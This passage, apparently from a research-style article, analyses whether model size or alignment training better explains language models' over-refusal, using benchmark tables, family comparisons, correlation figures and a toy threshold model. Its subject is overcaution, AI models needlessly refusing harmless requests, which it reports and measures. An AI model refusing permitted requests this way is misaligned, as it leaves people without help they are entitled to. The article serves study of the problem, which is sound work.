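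| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 69.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 72.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 74.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 72.4 | 98.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73.8 | 97.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 69.7 | 97.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.3 | 97.4 |

Gemma 3 is a useful comparison because its safety score hardly changes with size. Its over-refusal score (higher is better) rose by 5.7 points from 1B to 4B and by another 4.6 from 4B to 27B, so it kept improving past the supposed threshold. Qwen3.5's over-refusal score did level off at 4B, but its safety score fell by 11 points between 2B and 4B, so the 4B model may refuse fewer harmless requests partly because it is less cautious in general. The larger GPT-oss model did slightly worse than the smaller one, mainly on OR-Bench.

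Size seems to matter about as much as training method in the last three rows, where the safety scores are nearly equal. Gemma 4 31B scored 11.5 points higher on over-refusal than Gemma 2 27B, an older model of similar size, and 15.6 points higher than Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model tested. The two generations differ in more than their alignment training, so the 11.5-point gap can't be attributed to that training alone.

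Most of the evidence that alignment is the main influence comes from behaviour other than needless refusals. When DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate R1, the model's score on deliberately altered text fell from 56.9 to 2.6, but its over-refusal score fell only from 90.3 to 89.2. This shows that post-training can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its size, but the result provides little evidence about needless refusals.

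Deniz and colleagues treat sizes within a family as sharing the same post-training, which would make these comparisons fair tests of size. But Meta tailored its post-training mixtures by model size for Llama 3, and the Qwen Team distilled its smaller Qwen3 models, so the assumption doesn't hold for either family. In Qwen3.5, the score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 62.8 at 2B to 98.6 at 4B, which suggests that something besides size changed in that family too.

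Safety and over-refusal are only loosely connected across models. Deniz and colleagues found that avoiding needless refusals had a correlation of −0.39 with resisting jailbreaks and −0.22 with the general safety score. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032), though the rate of needless refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Some developers evidently achieve safety with far fewer needless refusals than others.

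### Why comparisons within and between families disagree

A simple model of refusal shows how size can matter in every family and still leave no trend across families. Imagine that a model gives each request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than borderline ones, but the two groups overlap. Their averages are two standard deviations apart in a small model and three in a large one, which is better at telling them apart. The recipe sets the threshold. A strict developer wants the model to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and a lenient one accepts 80%. If the scores follow normal distributions, the models will refuse these shares of borderline requests:

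| Developer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36% | 9% |
| Lenient | 12% | 2% |

Within either family, the large model refuses far fewer harmless requests. But the lenient developer's small model refuses 12% of them and the strict developer's large model refuses 9%, so someone who compares only those two may conclude that size hardly matters. If strict developers mostly release large models and lenient developers mostly release small ones, the trend across families could disappear or even reverse.

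The recipe can also improve how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, as Meta tried to do with borderline examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety examples that explain why a request is harmful with examples that only state a refusal. Models trained on the explanations answered more harmless requests and still rarely complied with harmful ones. Cutting each explanation to one sentence kept most of the benefit, so most of it didn't come from longer responses. The same trends appeared in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

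A better training method may help small models most. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, switching from ThinkSafe to OPSA reduced needless refusals much more in Qwen3-0.6B than in Qwen3-8B.
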